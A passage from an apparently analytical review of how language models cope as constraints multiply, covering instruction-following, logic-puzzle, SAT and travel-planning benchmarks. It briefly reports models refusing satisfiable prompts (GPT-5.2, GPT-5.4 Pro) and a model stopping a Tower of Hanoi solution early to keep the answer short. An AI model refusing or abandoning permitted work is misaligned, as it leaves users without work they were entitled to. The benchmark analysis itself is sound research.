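Some failures had little to do with the constraints. Most models could produce only 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning they wrote out. When Vasileva gave Claude 4.7 Opus four times as many tokens, it rose from tenth place to second. Some answers also passed without useful content. In 82% of the answers that passed a constraint on the number of code blocks, models had left the blocks empty.

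### Whether failures are independent

Vasileva argues that constraints fail almost independently of one another, so the chance of meeting all of them is roughly the product of their separate pass rates. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the average correlation was 0.067, where 0 means that two constraints fail independently and 1 means that they always pass or fail together. The correlation was highest for pairs that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, an answer with six sentences fails both a requirement for exactly five sentences and a requirement that the first letters of its sentences spell a five-letter word.

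Multiplying the average pass rates underestimates how often all the constraints are met. If eight constraints each had an independent 41% chance of being met, all eight would be met about 0.08% of the time (0.41^8). The observed rate is 5.7%, roughly 70 times as high.

Part of the discrepancy comes from averaging models with very different pass rates. At eight constraints, GPT-5.5 passed 80.2% of them, which would give a joint success rate of 17%, while Kimi K2.6 passed 14.7%, which would give almost zero. Raising each model's pass rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, still only about a quarter of the observed joint success rate.

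GPT-5.5's results show the same discrepancy within a single model. With six constraints, it passed 85.8% of them. If failures were independent, it would have satisfied all six 40% of the time, but it did so at least half the time. One reason is that some sets of constraints are easier than others, which raises the average joint success rate. Another is that some events make many constraints fail in the same answer, which leaves more of the other answers completely right. For example, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to attempt about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its final answer between the required tags only 47% of the time, and when it didn't, the scoring program could score its reasoning instead.

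With eight constraints, even a weak correlation between them greatly raises the chance of meeting them all. If each is met 41% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.067, the beta-binomial, a standard model for correlated yes-or-no results, gives a joint success rate of 0.5%. This is six times what the rate would be if the constraints were independent.

Vasileva also compared the rate at which all constraints in a prompt were met with the rate expected if constraints were independent. The observed rate was higher at every prompt length up to 11 constraints. The largest gap, 26 percentage points, was for prompts with a single constraint, which has no other constraint to depend on. The expected rate seems to be calculated from each constraint's pass rate averaged over prompts of all lengths, which is too low for short prompts, so these gaps don't measure dependence between constraints.

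Harada and colleagues gave models up to ten compatible instructions for a piece of writing. They predicted how often the models would follow all of them by multiplying the pass rates of the individual instructions. For ten instructions, the predictions were off by an average of 34 percentage points when the rates came from prompts with only one instruction, but by only two points when the rates came from prompts with all ten.

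*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o followed 94% of instructions given alone but 85% of those given in groups of ten. If the model followed each instruction independently of the others, it would follow all ten 54% of the time at the first rate and 20% at the second. It actually followed all ten 21% of the time. Independence can therefore be a good approximation for one model following simple, compatible instructions, but only if testers already know how often it follows each one when the others are present.

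### General load and pairwise conflict

The pass rate for each constraint could fall for two reasons. Under **general load**, every added instruction makes a model slightly worse at following all the others, regardless of their content. Under **pairwise conflict**, particular instructions make each other harder to follow. The number of constraints should be enough to predict a decline caused by general load, but predicting one caused by pairwise conflict also requires knowing which constraints appear together.

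Vasileva concludes from the weak correlations that conflict isn't responsible, but weak correlations can't rule it out. In the essay about renewable energy, the limit on word length may push a model towards short, common words such as "the", making the letter "e" harder to avoid. One overlong word elsewhere in the essay wouldn't change that, so the two constraints needn't fail in the same answers. Detecting such a conflict requires comparing how often a model avoids the letter with and without the word-length limit, but Vasileva calculated the correlations only from prompts that contained both constraints.

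The test also excluded sets of constraints that contradicted one another or would make the checking programs unreliable. Vasileva's software filtered these out before giving models any prompts, rejecting about 32% of random sets of four, 82% of sets of eight and 98% of sets of twelve. This filtering was necessary for a fair test, but it means the results apply only to compatible constraints.

In a separate test, Vasileva gave models contradictory constraints, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". No answer can satisfy both, so this pair is harder than any set of twelve constraints in the main test. Models nearly always included the required word, which broke the ban on the letter.

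Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, studied milder cases they call soft conflicts, in which two instructions are difficult but possible to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words and never repeating a word. They had a model try every pair of instructions in each prompt and computed the prompt's conflict score from how often the model broke at least one of the two. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average score rose from 0.24 for prompts with two instructions to 2.03 for prompts with ten, while the share of instructions the model followed fell from 88% to 66%.

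However, the score grows with the number of instructions even if no pair becomes harder. It is the sum of the failures for every pair, with each pair counted twice, divided by the number of instructions. Dividing again by the number of other instructions (one for a prompt with two, nine for a prompt with ten) gives the failure rate of an average pair. That rate stays between 22% and 24% for prompts of every length. If the model follows each of two instructions 88% of the time and its failures are independent, it breaks at least one of them about 23% of the time. The scores therefore don't show that conflict causes the decline. To show that, the researchers would also need to know how often the model follows each instruction alone.

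Harada and colleagues found a more convincing example in a coding test. When the only style instruction was to keep lines of code under a maximum length, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 97% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 99%. When five more style instructions were added, their compliance with the length limit fell to 2% and 20%. One of the added instructions was to include a copy of a software license, whose long sentences could easily exceed the limit. The general load of extra instructions seems unlikely to cause so large a drop in compliance with one rule. Yet multiplying the pass rates for each instruction, measured when the instructions were given together, predicted how often the models followed all of them to within about one percentage point. The product of the pass rates can therefore predict joint success well even when instructions interfere strongly with each other.

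Most instructions interact because they apply to the same text, so Kutomanov isolated general load by using rules that each apply to a different word. The model had to replace those words with others in a meaningless string of words, and following one rule never changed what another required. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, still became less accurate as the number of rules grew. It made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules, or about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing.

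Adding instructions therefore lowers performance even when they don't conflict. But the average pass rate of the models Vasileva tested, many of them much stronger, fell by more than two fifths by the eighth constraint. The number of instructions alone probably doesn't explain so steep a fall, unless instructions like counting characters use far more of a model's capacity than replacing a word does.

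### From dozens of rules to thousands of keywords

The kind of instruction affects how quickly performance falls. In Vasileva's test, pass rates fell from their initial levels about twice as fast for constraints on the structure and order of the text as for constraints on particular words and letters. Even in prompts with at least eight constraints, the pass rate for avoiding a forbidden word was still 89% of its initial level.

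Vasileva suggests that the most vulnerable constraints are those a model has to track throughout its answer. The checking programs also gave partial scores. An answer with 48 words instead of 50, for example, failed but scored 96%. For the rule that every word must be different, the average partial score was 79% but the pass rate was 28%, which suggests that models applied the rule but made mistakes. For including required words, the two figures differed by only two percentage points. As more constraints were added, pass rates generally fell faster for those with larger gaps between the two figures.

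The ban on a letter is an exception. A model has to observe it in every word, and the gap was 49 points, but the ban's pass rate in prompts with at least eight constraints was still 95% of its initial rate. When models broke the rule in the essay itself, they usually broke it in the first fifth of the answer. Having to track a constraint therefore doesn't always make it vulnerable to added ones.

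*VCIFBench* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions about videos, also shows that the mix of constraint types affects success. Joint success fell from 57% with two constraints to 7.5% with eight, although only 12 samples had eight. But Gemini 3 Pro did better with five constraints than with four, because the sets of four more often required it to select or summarize the right content from the video, while the sets of five had more rules about format and style.

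In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested only one kind of instruction, which was to include a specific word. They asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 such words. When the list had 500 words, even the best models included only 68% of them.

Newer models do far better. In 2026, Arize, which sells tools for monitoring agents, repeated the experiment in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words because current models included all 500. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words in a list of 5,000.

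GPT-5.5's pass rate per constraint was 99% with 5,000 keywords but 53% with 12 of Vasileva's mixed constraints. A 99% pass rate on 5,000 keywords still means 50 are missing, so its joint success rate on the longest lists was probably close to zero. But the difference in pass rates is strong evidence against using the number of constraints to measure difficulty without specifying their kind. A model can include a keyword almost anywhere in a report, whereas an exact character count depends on every word in the answer.

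*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested lists between these extremes, with 10 to 160 rules for a short essay. Every prompt included the same five rules, which set the word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words. Compliance fell as the lists grew, as Jaroslawicz and colleagues also found, although Eliav mainly measured the share of answers that followed every rule. By 80 rules, that share was at or near zero for all five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

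Independent errors adding up can't fully explain Sonnet 5's results. The prediction below assumes that each additional set of ten rules is as easy to follow as the first.

| Rules | Sonnet 5's perfect answers | Predicted from its result with 10 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 94% |
| 20 | 75% | 88% |
| 40 | 24% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% |

The prediction is likely to be too low, because the first ten rules include all five structural ones, which are harder to follow than the word rules that come later. The shortfall means that the rules became harder to follow together. The cause could be load, since a longer list gives a model more words to remember, or conflict, since the model must fit more words into an essay of limited length.

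Eliav also varied the placement and format of the rules. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to the user's message raised the share of rules that some models followed and lowered it for others, by up to nine percentage points. No format, such as bullet points or a table, worked best for every model.

The instructions that developers write for real agents are more like Vasileva's mixed constraints than a list of keywords. *AGENTIF* (2025) is a benchmark built from such instructions, which average 1,723 words and contain about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov, the best model tested followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely. OpenAI's GPT-6 models weren't in any of these tests, so the limits for the best current agents may be higher.

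### Whether there is a phase transition

Vasileva describes the collapse in joint success as a phase transition, the physics term for an abrupt change such as water freezing. Random 3-SAT problems also have a phase transition, at the threshold where solutions suddenly become rare.

Vasileva's average curve has no such point. It is close to e^(−0.376k), so each added constraint removes about 31% of the remaining joint success, whether it is the second or the seventh. The curve has to cross 50% somewhere, but the proportional loss per constraint doesn't change there, so "steady decline" would be a better name. Vasileva acknowledges that the decline, unlike the one in 3-SAT, doesn't require constraints to interact.

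The near-zero results at 80 rules, which Eliav calls a hard floor, could also occur without a threshold. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow all 80 in only 1.7% of attempts. Some of the models that Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested came closer to having a threshold. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included almost every keyword until the list reached a certain length, then their pass rates fell quickly. Those rates are measured per constraint, so the drop isn't just the result of small failure rates compounding.

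### Planning, self-correction and retries

Vasileva had three models plan before writing and found no consistent benefit. Planning should have helped if the models were failing because they started writing without organizing the constraints. GPT-5.5's joint success dropped below half at seven constraints when it planned, and at eight when it had the same amount of room but no instruction to plan. Extra room mattered more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose limit rose from three constraints to five without any planning.

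Asking models to check and revise their answers raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's joint success by 11.5 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 3.7, but didn't help Claude 4.7 Opus. Elder and colleagues found that part of the difficulty is recognizing a good revision. Llama 3.3 70B wrote five revisions of each answer and chose one by judging how many instructions each followed. With ten instructions per prompt, this raised the share of instructions followed from 66% to 70%. When a program with the correct checks chose instead, the share rose to 75%.

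Vasileva also gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt satisfied every constraint. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed at least once in five tries 67% of the time. The largest gains were 22 to 24 percentage points, less than half of the 51 to 54 expected from independent attempts. The attempts were almost always worded differently but tended to fail on the same prompts, much as GPT-5 repeatedly fails the same METR tasks. So failures can repeat across attempts even when constraints fail almost independently within an answer.

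Reminders can help when instructions are scattered through a conversation, as they often are for an agent. Kutomanov describes the MMMT-IF test, in which instructions accumulate over as many as 20 turns and up to six apply at once. Repeating all of them at the end raised the share that models followed by 22 percentage points on average. Much of the difficulty therefore came from finding the earlier instructions, which counting constraints doesn't measure.

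## Logic puzzles and planning tasks with a set number of constraints

In a logic puzzle, a clue often settles nothing until the model combines it with other clues, whereas a model can work the word "solar" into an essay without planning every other sentence first. Researchers can also control how many constraints a puzzle has, how tight they are (how few of the possible answers satisfy them all) and how much searching a solution takes. If models fail because of the number of constraints, changing the tightness or the amount of searching should make little difference.

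### Logic grids

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, tested models on 1,000 puzzles about people who live in a row of houses. Each person has a name, a favorite drink, a hobby and so on. The model has to work out who lives where from clues, such as that the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker. With N houses and M attributes, the number of ways to fill in the grid is

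(N!)^M

because the N values of each attribute can go in any order. Three houses with four attributes allow 1,296 grids, while four houses with three attributes allow 13,824, although both grids have 12 cells. Six houses with six attributes allow more than 10^17.

Every puzzle has exactly one solution. The puzzle generator starts from a solution, lists the clues that are true of it, and removes clues at random as long as the rest still rule out every other solution. About ten clues remain on average. Putting some of the removed clues back would raise the constraint count but would probably make the puzzle easier, since a model could use whichever clues led most directly to the answer.

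Lin and colleagues also ran each puzzle through Z3, a widely used solver, and counted how many times the solver's guesses led to a contradiction and it had to backtrack, which is called a conflict. Most models struggled once a puzzle had more than about ten million possible grids or caused more than 20 conflicts. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, could handle much harder puzzles than the others.

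| Possible grids | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 97% | 98% | 85% | 81% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 92% | 96% | 29% | 23% |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 78% | 74% | 4% | 2% |
| Over 10 billion | 43% | 29% | 1% | 0% |

An early version of o1 also reasoned more on puzzles that required more search, using roughly 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts. Above 30 conflicts, its reasoning stopped getting longer, which may be why it failed so many of the largest puzzles. But bigger grids also need more clues, so we can't tell from these results whether the clues or the search caused the failures.

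They do show that wrong cells cluster in the same puzzles, rather than occurring independently as p^k assumes. DeepSeek-R1 solved 28.5% of the largest puzzles, which have 24 to 36 cells. If its errors were independent, that score would require getting about 96% of cells right, and a typical failed grid would contain only one or two mistakes. Across all the puzzles, however, it got only 80.5% of cells right. Given the grid sizes and its success rate at each size, it must have got fewer than half the cells right in the puzzles it failed. Either one wrong deduction led to many others or the model never finished the grid.

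Small models have since caught up on puzzles of moderate size. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model small enough for a laptop, failed 8.5% of small puzzles, 11.2% of medium ones and 21.7% of large ones. If the paper's size categories match the original ones, the model does about as well on large puzzles as o1 did. Some of its failures came from missing answers or wrong column headings rather than faulty logic.

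### Satisfiability near the hardest ratio

Researchers can tighten or loosen the constraints in random 3-SAT problems without changing the number of variables. The problems are hardest for search programs near 4.27 clauses per variable, where solutions become rare.

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, looked for the same pattern in models. They generated about 5,000 problems with up to ten variables and presented them as restaurant orders. A diner who likes nachos and ratatouille but dislikes pie is satisfied if the group orders nachos or ratatouille, or if it doesn't order pie. The model had to choose an order that satisfied every diner or report that none existed.

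GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well when there were few clauses, fell to about 10% accuracy near the hardest ratio of clauses to variables, and recovered when there were many clauses. Their accuracy wouldn't have recovered if every added clause were just another chance to fail. But the recovery could be misleading, because nearly all random problems far above that ratio have no solution, and a model can often be right just by answering that none exists.

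The results on solvable problems are better evidence. Hazra and colleagues calculated the share of possible orders that would satisfy everyone, and the four models did better when that share was larger, both near the hardest ratio and away from it. DeepSeek-R1 did about equally well whatever the share. Its written reasoning resembled a search that tries a choice and backtracks after reaching a contradiction. Tightness may therefore matter most for models that guess an answer without searching much, since they are more likely to guess correctly when many answers are correct.

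Larger problems gave a different curve. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models on problems with 75 variables and 3.5 to 5.5 clauses per variable. Most models did almost perfectly at the low end of that range and scored close to zero at the high end, with no recovery, because they called nearly every problem solvable. GPT-5 did so less often, but its results showed no sudden change at the threshold either.

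Zhang and colleagues tested models on pairs of problems so that a model couldn't score well by always giving the same answer. Each pair had a problem with no solution and a version made solvable by editing one clause, such as changing "A is true" to "A is false". A model got credit only if it judged both correctly, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. GPT-5 judged 79% of pairs correctly when the problems had 25 variables and about 90 to 100 clauses. With 50 variables it scored 35%, and only about a fifth of its runs finished in time.

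The number of clauses per variable was about the same at both sizes, so tightness can't explain that drop. The number of clauses and the amount of search both grew, so either could explain it. Solvers can handle 2-SAT without searching, and GPT-5 still did well on 2-SAT problems with 50 variables, which suggests that the drop came from the amount of search. The comparison is imperfect because 2-SAT problems stop having solutions at about one clause per variable, so they probably had fewer clauses as well.

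*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) compares four kinds of formula while keeping the number of clauses at 50. On average, the seven models tested did worst on formulas built around cycles of implications or groups of equivalent variables, and clearly better on one of the other kinds. The paper also notes that a clause count includes both clauses that decide the answer and clauses that don't affect it. Two formulas with 50 clauses can therefore require very different amounts of reasoning.

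Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tested whether the work a solver has to do could replace the clause count as a measure of difficulty, using formulas that describe networks. Each line in a network is on or off, and each point has a rule requiring either an odd or an even number of its lines to be on. Every line touches two points, so adding up the lines that are on at each point always gives an even total. Verma chose rules that require an odd total, so none of these formulas has a solution.

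Some of the networks were shaped like ladders, with a treewidth of two, so a short proof can be built by working from one end to the other. The others were tangled, and any proof of the standard kind becomes enormous as they grow. Both sorts had nearly the same number of clauses per variable. Verma added random formulas that also had no solution and had more than twice as many clauses per variable. These were the easiest for the solver.

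| Formula | Typical solver conflicts at about 60 variables | Llama 3.3 correct | Llama 4 correct | Mistral Large 3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangled network | 5,550 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder | 117 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, many clauses | 44 | 27% | 0% | 2% |

Two of the three models did better on ladders and the third did much worse, though the models were given smaller formulas than those used for the conflict counts. Neither the number of clauses per variable nor the amount of work the solver did correctly ranked the formulas by difficulty for all three models.

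This evidence against linkage is weaker than it looks. A model that called every formula solvable would score zero on all three kinds, and most of the scores are below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Llama 3.3 got all five well-known formulas right in their usual form, but only 7% right after Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which leaves the logic unchanged. It was probably recognizing those formulas instead of solving them. If a model isn't searching for a solution, we shouldn't expect its score to fall when the search gets harder. The test would be more informative with strong reasoning models, but the one Verma tried on the same formulas gave no usable verdict in 78% of cases.

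### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

The best-known puzzle experiment on reasoning models comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which Apple researchers published in June 2025. They tested models on four puzzles, increasing the size of each step by step, and accuracy eventually fell to almost zero on all four. Most of the debate about the paper concerned two of the puzzles.

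In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. With ten disks, it made around 100 correct moves before its first mistake. But it failed River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves, and never made more than about four correct moves in that puzzle.

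Interacting constraints could explain the contrast. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple routine that determines every move. In River Crossing, each trip changes who is on both banks, and the rule about agents has to hold on each bank and in the boat. But Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more than a few people are rare on the web, so the models may have seen hardly any in training. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

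Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the apparent collapse came from the design of the test. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the original experiment included such puzzles and counted every one as a failure. In the Tower of Hanoi, models had to write out every move at about ten tokens each, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allowed complete solutions for only up to roughly 12 disks.

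Lawsen acknowledged that this limit can't explain failures at eight or nine disks. He argued that models were choosing to stop early, and pointed to a replication in which one wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When he asked several models for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

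Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, dropping the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They added that models usually went wrong long before reaching their token limit. With eight disks, the first mistake came around move 40 of 255. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when it chose the most likely token every time instead of sampling at random. Giving models the algorithm didn't help either, in the Tower of Hanoi or in a less familiar checker-swapping puzzle.

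These numbers don't fit a constant chance of error per move. A model with a 1-in-40 chance of error on each move would finish the five-disk tower less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always finished it. Its first mistake with ten disks also came later than its typical first mistake with eight.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the solution.

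The River Crossing tests used only puzzles that have a solution. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which takes almost 200 trips. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where it also used the most tokens.

The boat for four makes the puzzle easy because one pair can stay in it and ferry the others over, a pair at a time, so every actor always has the right agent nearby. Going from five pairs to 100 adds thousands of possible clashes between actors and agents, but this routine avoids them all. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so a solver has to find one of the few sequences that work. The experiment covers one model and ten attempts at each size, but a simple constraint count doesn't easily explain why the model did better on the larger puzzle, which has far more constraints and a much longer solution.

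Part of the original finding still holds. Solution length is a poor guide to difficulty, and models of that period lost track of the Tower of Hanoi well before they reached their token limits. The claim of a general collapse in reasoning has weaker support. Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the small river-crossing puzzles with a two-person boat, so the three-pair failure that Shojaee and colleagues still emphasize was a weakness of the models they tested.

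Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) also report collapses in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, they tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, such as Sudoku, graph coloring and the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond some level of complexity, and doing better on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

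However, Utsho and colleagues define the point of collapse as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and any falling curve has one. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would succeed 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse, even though the model is equally accurate on every move.

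### From early planning tests to CRAB-Bench

Planning benchmarks add practical details such as prices and travel times, and early models did badly on them. In TravelPlanner (2024), a model must plan a trip of several days that stays within a budget and meets the traveler's preferences. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan for 0.6% of the requests. On the trip-planning tasks in Natural Plan (2024), GPT-4 solved 31.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 34.8%, but no model reached 5% when a trip covered ten cities.

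PlanBench includes problems about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of them. By late 2024, an early version of o1 solved 97.8%, but only 52.8% when researchers replaced the ordinary words for blocks and moves with misleading ones. The reworded problems had the same constraints and needed the same search. As with the renamed formulas in Verma's test, familiarity made a large difference that neither the number of constraints nor task duration would predict.

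In all three benchmarks, larger problems tend to have more constraints, more steps and more possible plans. A more recent travel benchmark, *CRAB-Bench* (Wang, Sivaraman and Li, 2026), separates these factors better. In each of its 200 tasks, an agent must book an outbound flight, a return flight, a hotel and an attraction for a simulated customer. The agent searches for each booking separately, using 19 tools, and is not told which combinations work.

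CRAB-Bench builds each task from a constraint graph whose nodes are the four bookings. Some constraints apply to one booking, such as a morning flight or a hotel with at least three stars. Others link bookings, such as a limit on the total price or a hotel stay that must start when the flight arrives. The task generator first finds one to four valid trips, then adds about 2,000 misleading options to the database. Most of these break a requirement by themselves. Around 200 look fine alone but don't fit any available combination, such as a $400 hotel when the cheapest flight costs $350 and the budget is $700.

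An agent can choose a flight that meets every flight requirement and still be unable to complete the trip. In the hardest group of tasks, only one of more than 60 billion combinations is a valid trip.

| Trips used to build the task | Average number of valid trips | Valid trips for every 10,000 misleading options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 37 |
| 3 | 26.6 | 132 |
| 4 | 52.9 | 262 |

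The number of valid trips multiplies because an agent can often combine the flight from one valid trip with the hotel from another. Agents generally did better when more trips were valid, even though they had to make the same four bookings and avoid about as many misleading options. Qwen3 Coder Next, the weakest of the four agents, improved substantially only in the group with the most valid trips. The general trend matches the satisfiability and River Crossing results, in which having few solutions made problems harder.

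The test of linked constraints compares tasks where the customer must leave on a particular day with tasks where the customer can leave on any of five days. Both kinds of task had about 2,000 misleading options. On average, 2.5 links between bookings mattered in the fixed-date tasks, compared with 5.5 in the flexible ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the strongest agent, completed 61.5% of the fixed-date tasks and 33.3% of the flexible ones. The weakest agent completed 26.9% and 8.3%.

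Trips with flexible dates are harder to plan than trips with fixed dates, even though the customer has one fewer requirement. When the date is fixed, the agent can check each flight and hotel against it separately. When the date is open, the flight and hotel dates depend on one another, so changing one booking can mean changing the rest. Counting the links between bookings correctly predicts this difference in difficulty, while counting the customer's requirements would predict the opposite.

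DeepSeek's two scores fit p^k, though a formula with one free parameter can easily fit two points by chance. If DeepSeek handled each link correctly 82% of the time, it would complete 61% of tasks with 2.5 links and 34% of tasks with 5.5. The formula also doesn't account for other kinds of failure, which were common. Of the 356 failures that Wang and colleagues found by inspecting the final bookings, 37% came from trouble with payments and only 23% from booking the wrong items. In another 25%, the simulated customer gave up.

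The comparison also covers fewer tasks than the full benchmark. DeepSeek completed 61% of all 200 tasks, which is too high to be an average of its 61.5% on fixed-date tasks and 33.3% on flexible ones unless almost every task had a fixed date. All four percentages would fit 26 fixed-date and 24 flexible tasks, so they probably come from one group of 50. With so few tasks, a gap as large as DeepSeek's could arise by chance about once in 20 tries. All four agents did worse with flexible dates, but they did the same tasks, so an unusually hard set of flexible tasks would have lowered all their scores.

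None of the four agents was among the strongest available by the end of 2026. Their absolute scores are probably out of date, but the contrast between fixed and flexible dates may still hold.

### Handing the search to a solver

All these experiments measure how well a model searches for an answer on its own. An agent with tools can leave the search to a solver, which may make the same puzzle trivial. If so, the difficulty of a given number of constraints depends on the agent's tools.

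In *CP-Agent*, Szeider (2025) tested a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent on 101 problems, including timetables, packing problems, Sudoku and a classic zebra puzzle like those in ZebraLogic. The agent writes each problem's constraints as a Python program, runs a solver and revises the program if something goes wrong. It solved every problem in all three runs, taking 52 seconds on average.

One task was to replace letters with digits so that an addition with 20-digit numbers came out right. The agent first treated each number as a single variable, but numbers that large caused an error in the solver. It then succeeded by writing the addition column by column, with carries. In another task, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. The agent wrote down the position of everything after each crossing,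 added the rules and got the answer on the first attempt.

Solvers have been just as effective in travel planning. When researchers gave an early version of o1 all the information it needed for TravelPlanner, it produced acceptable plans for about 10% of requests. In 2024, Hao and colleagues kept the same budgets and preferences but had a language model translate the requests into constraints for a solver, and the success rate rose to 93.9%.

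Shojaee and colleagues didn't allow such tools. They compare tool use to solving integrals with software, which gives a student the right answers but doesn't show that the student understands calculus. That's a fair reason to exclude tools from a study of reasoning. But someone deciding whether to give an agent a scheduling job needs to know its success rate with the tools it will have.

Writing constraints for a solver can still be hard when there are many of them. Szeider gave six models ten of the problems, three times each, and their success rates ranged from 80% to 100%. Most of the three weakest models' failures came from a basketball scheduling problem with nine categories of constraint, including home and away patterns, rival teams and games on particular dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 solved it every time, while DeepSeek V3.2 and a Grok model never did.

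Three runs are too few to measure this precisely. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the basketball problem once in that test. In Szeider's separate test of a to-do list tool, it solved the same problem in all three runs without the tool and failed all three with it.

A solver doesn't always search quickly, either. Some runs in Szeider's test reached a 20-minute limit before the solver found an answer. The agent can make the search much harder by describing the problem badly, as it nearly did with the 20-digit numbers.

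### Finding the constraints

CP-Agent got its perfect score on CP-Bench after Szeider had corrected the benchmark. He clarified 31 ambiguous problem statements out of 101. One used the term "magic square" for a "magic sequence", which is a different kind of puzzle. Another, about finding the shortest route through several points, didn't specify whether to round the distances, which can change the best route. He also fixed 19 of the reference solutions used for scoring.

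Those changes were reasonable for a test of whether agents can write constraints. But people who use an agent to plan their staff rota won't usually have an expert rewrite the request first. They may also leave out conditions they consider obvious, such as not scheduling anyone for a morning shift right after a night shift. A solver will detect that two constraints contradict each other, but if the agent leaves one out, the solver can return a schedule that breaks it.

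Wang and colleagues used a constraint solver to create the tasks in CRAB-Bench, so a solver could presumably also find the valid trips if it had the full database and everything the customer wanted, but the agent has to collect both. Customers give a few basics at the start, such as the departure date and the length of the trip, and reveal their preferences only when the agent asks.

Wang and colleagues tested each agent with two kinds of simulated customer. One was cooperative, like those in earlier benchmarks. The other gave short replies, volunteered little information and showed some impatience, more like the people in studies of real conversations.

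| Agent | Cooperative customer | More realistic customer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 61% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 32% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 45% | 20% |

The trips, constraints and number of valid solutions were the same for both types of customer. With the more realistic customers, agents canceled bookings about twice as often, apparently because they booked before finding out what the customer wanted. Wang and colleagues identify withholding information as the most damaging customer behavior, although a curt style hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6 most, cutting its success rate on the hardest tasks from 48% to 20%. Impatient customers didn't lower success rates, possibly because they complained as soon as the agent made a mistake.

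## Whether success on the parts predicts success on the whole

An agent that can find a meeting in a calendar and can write a note may still fail to copy the meeting's details into a note. The product baseline accounts for some of these failures, because the whole task fails if either part does. But it assumes that an agent does each part as well within the whole task as it does alone. Researchers were testing that assumption well before AI agents existed, in work on compositional generalization, the ability to combine known parts in new ways.

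### Early tests of composition

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested small neural networks on SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands and the actions they call for. "Jump around right", for example, means turning right and then jumping, four times. The best network got 99.8% of commands right when the networks were trained on a random four-fifths of the set and tested on the rest. When they were trained only on commands of up to 22 actions and tested on those of 24 to 48, the best network got 20.8% right.

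The networks had seen every word in the longer commands during training. They failed partly because they stopped too early, and telling the best network how many actions to produce raised its score to 60.2%. Even with that help, its accuracy fell from 96% on commands requiring 24 actions to 23% on those requiring 48. If every action had the same independent chance of being right, accuracy at 48 actions would have been 96% squared, or about 92%.

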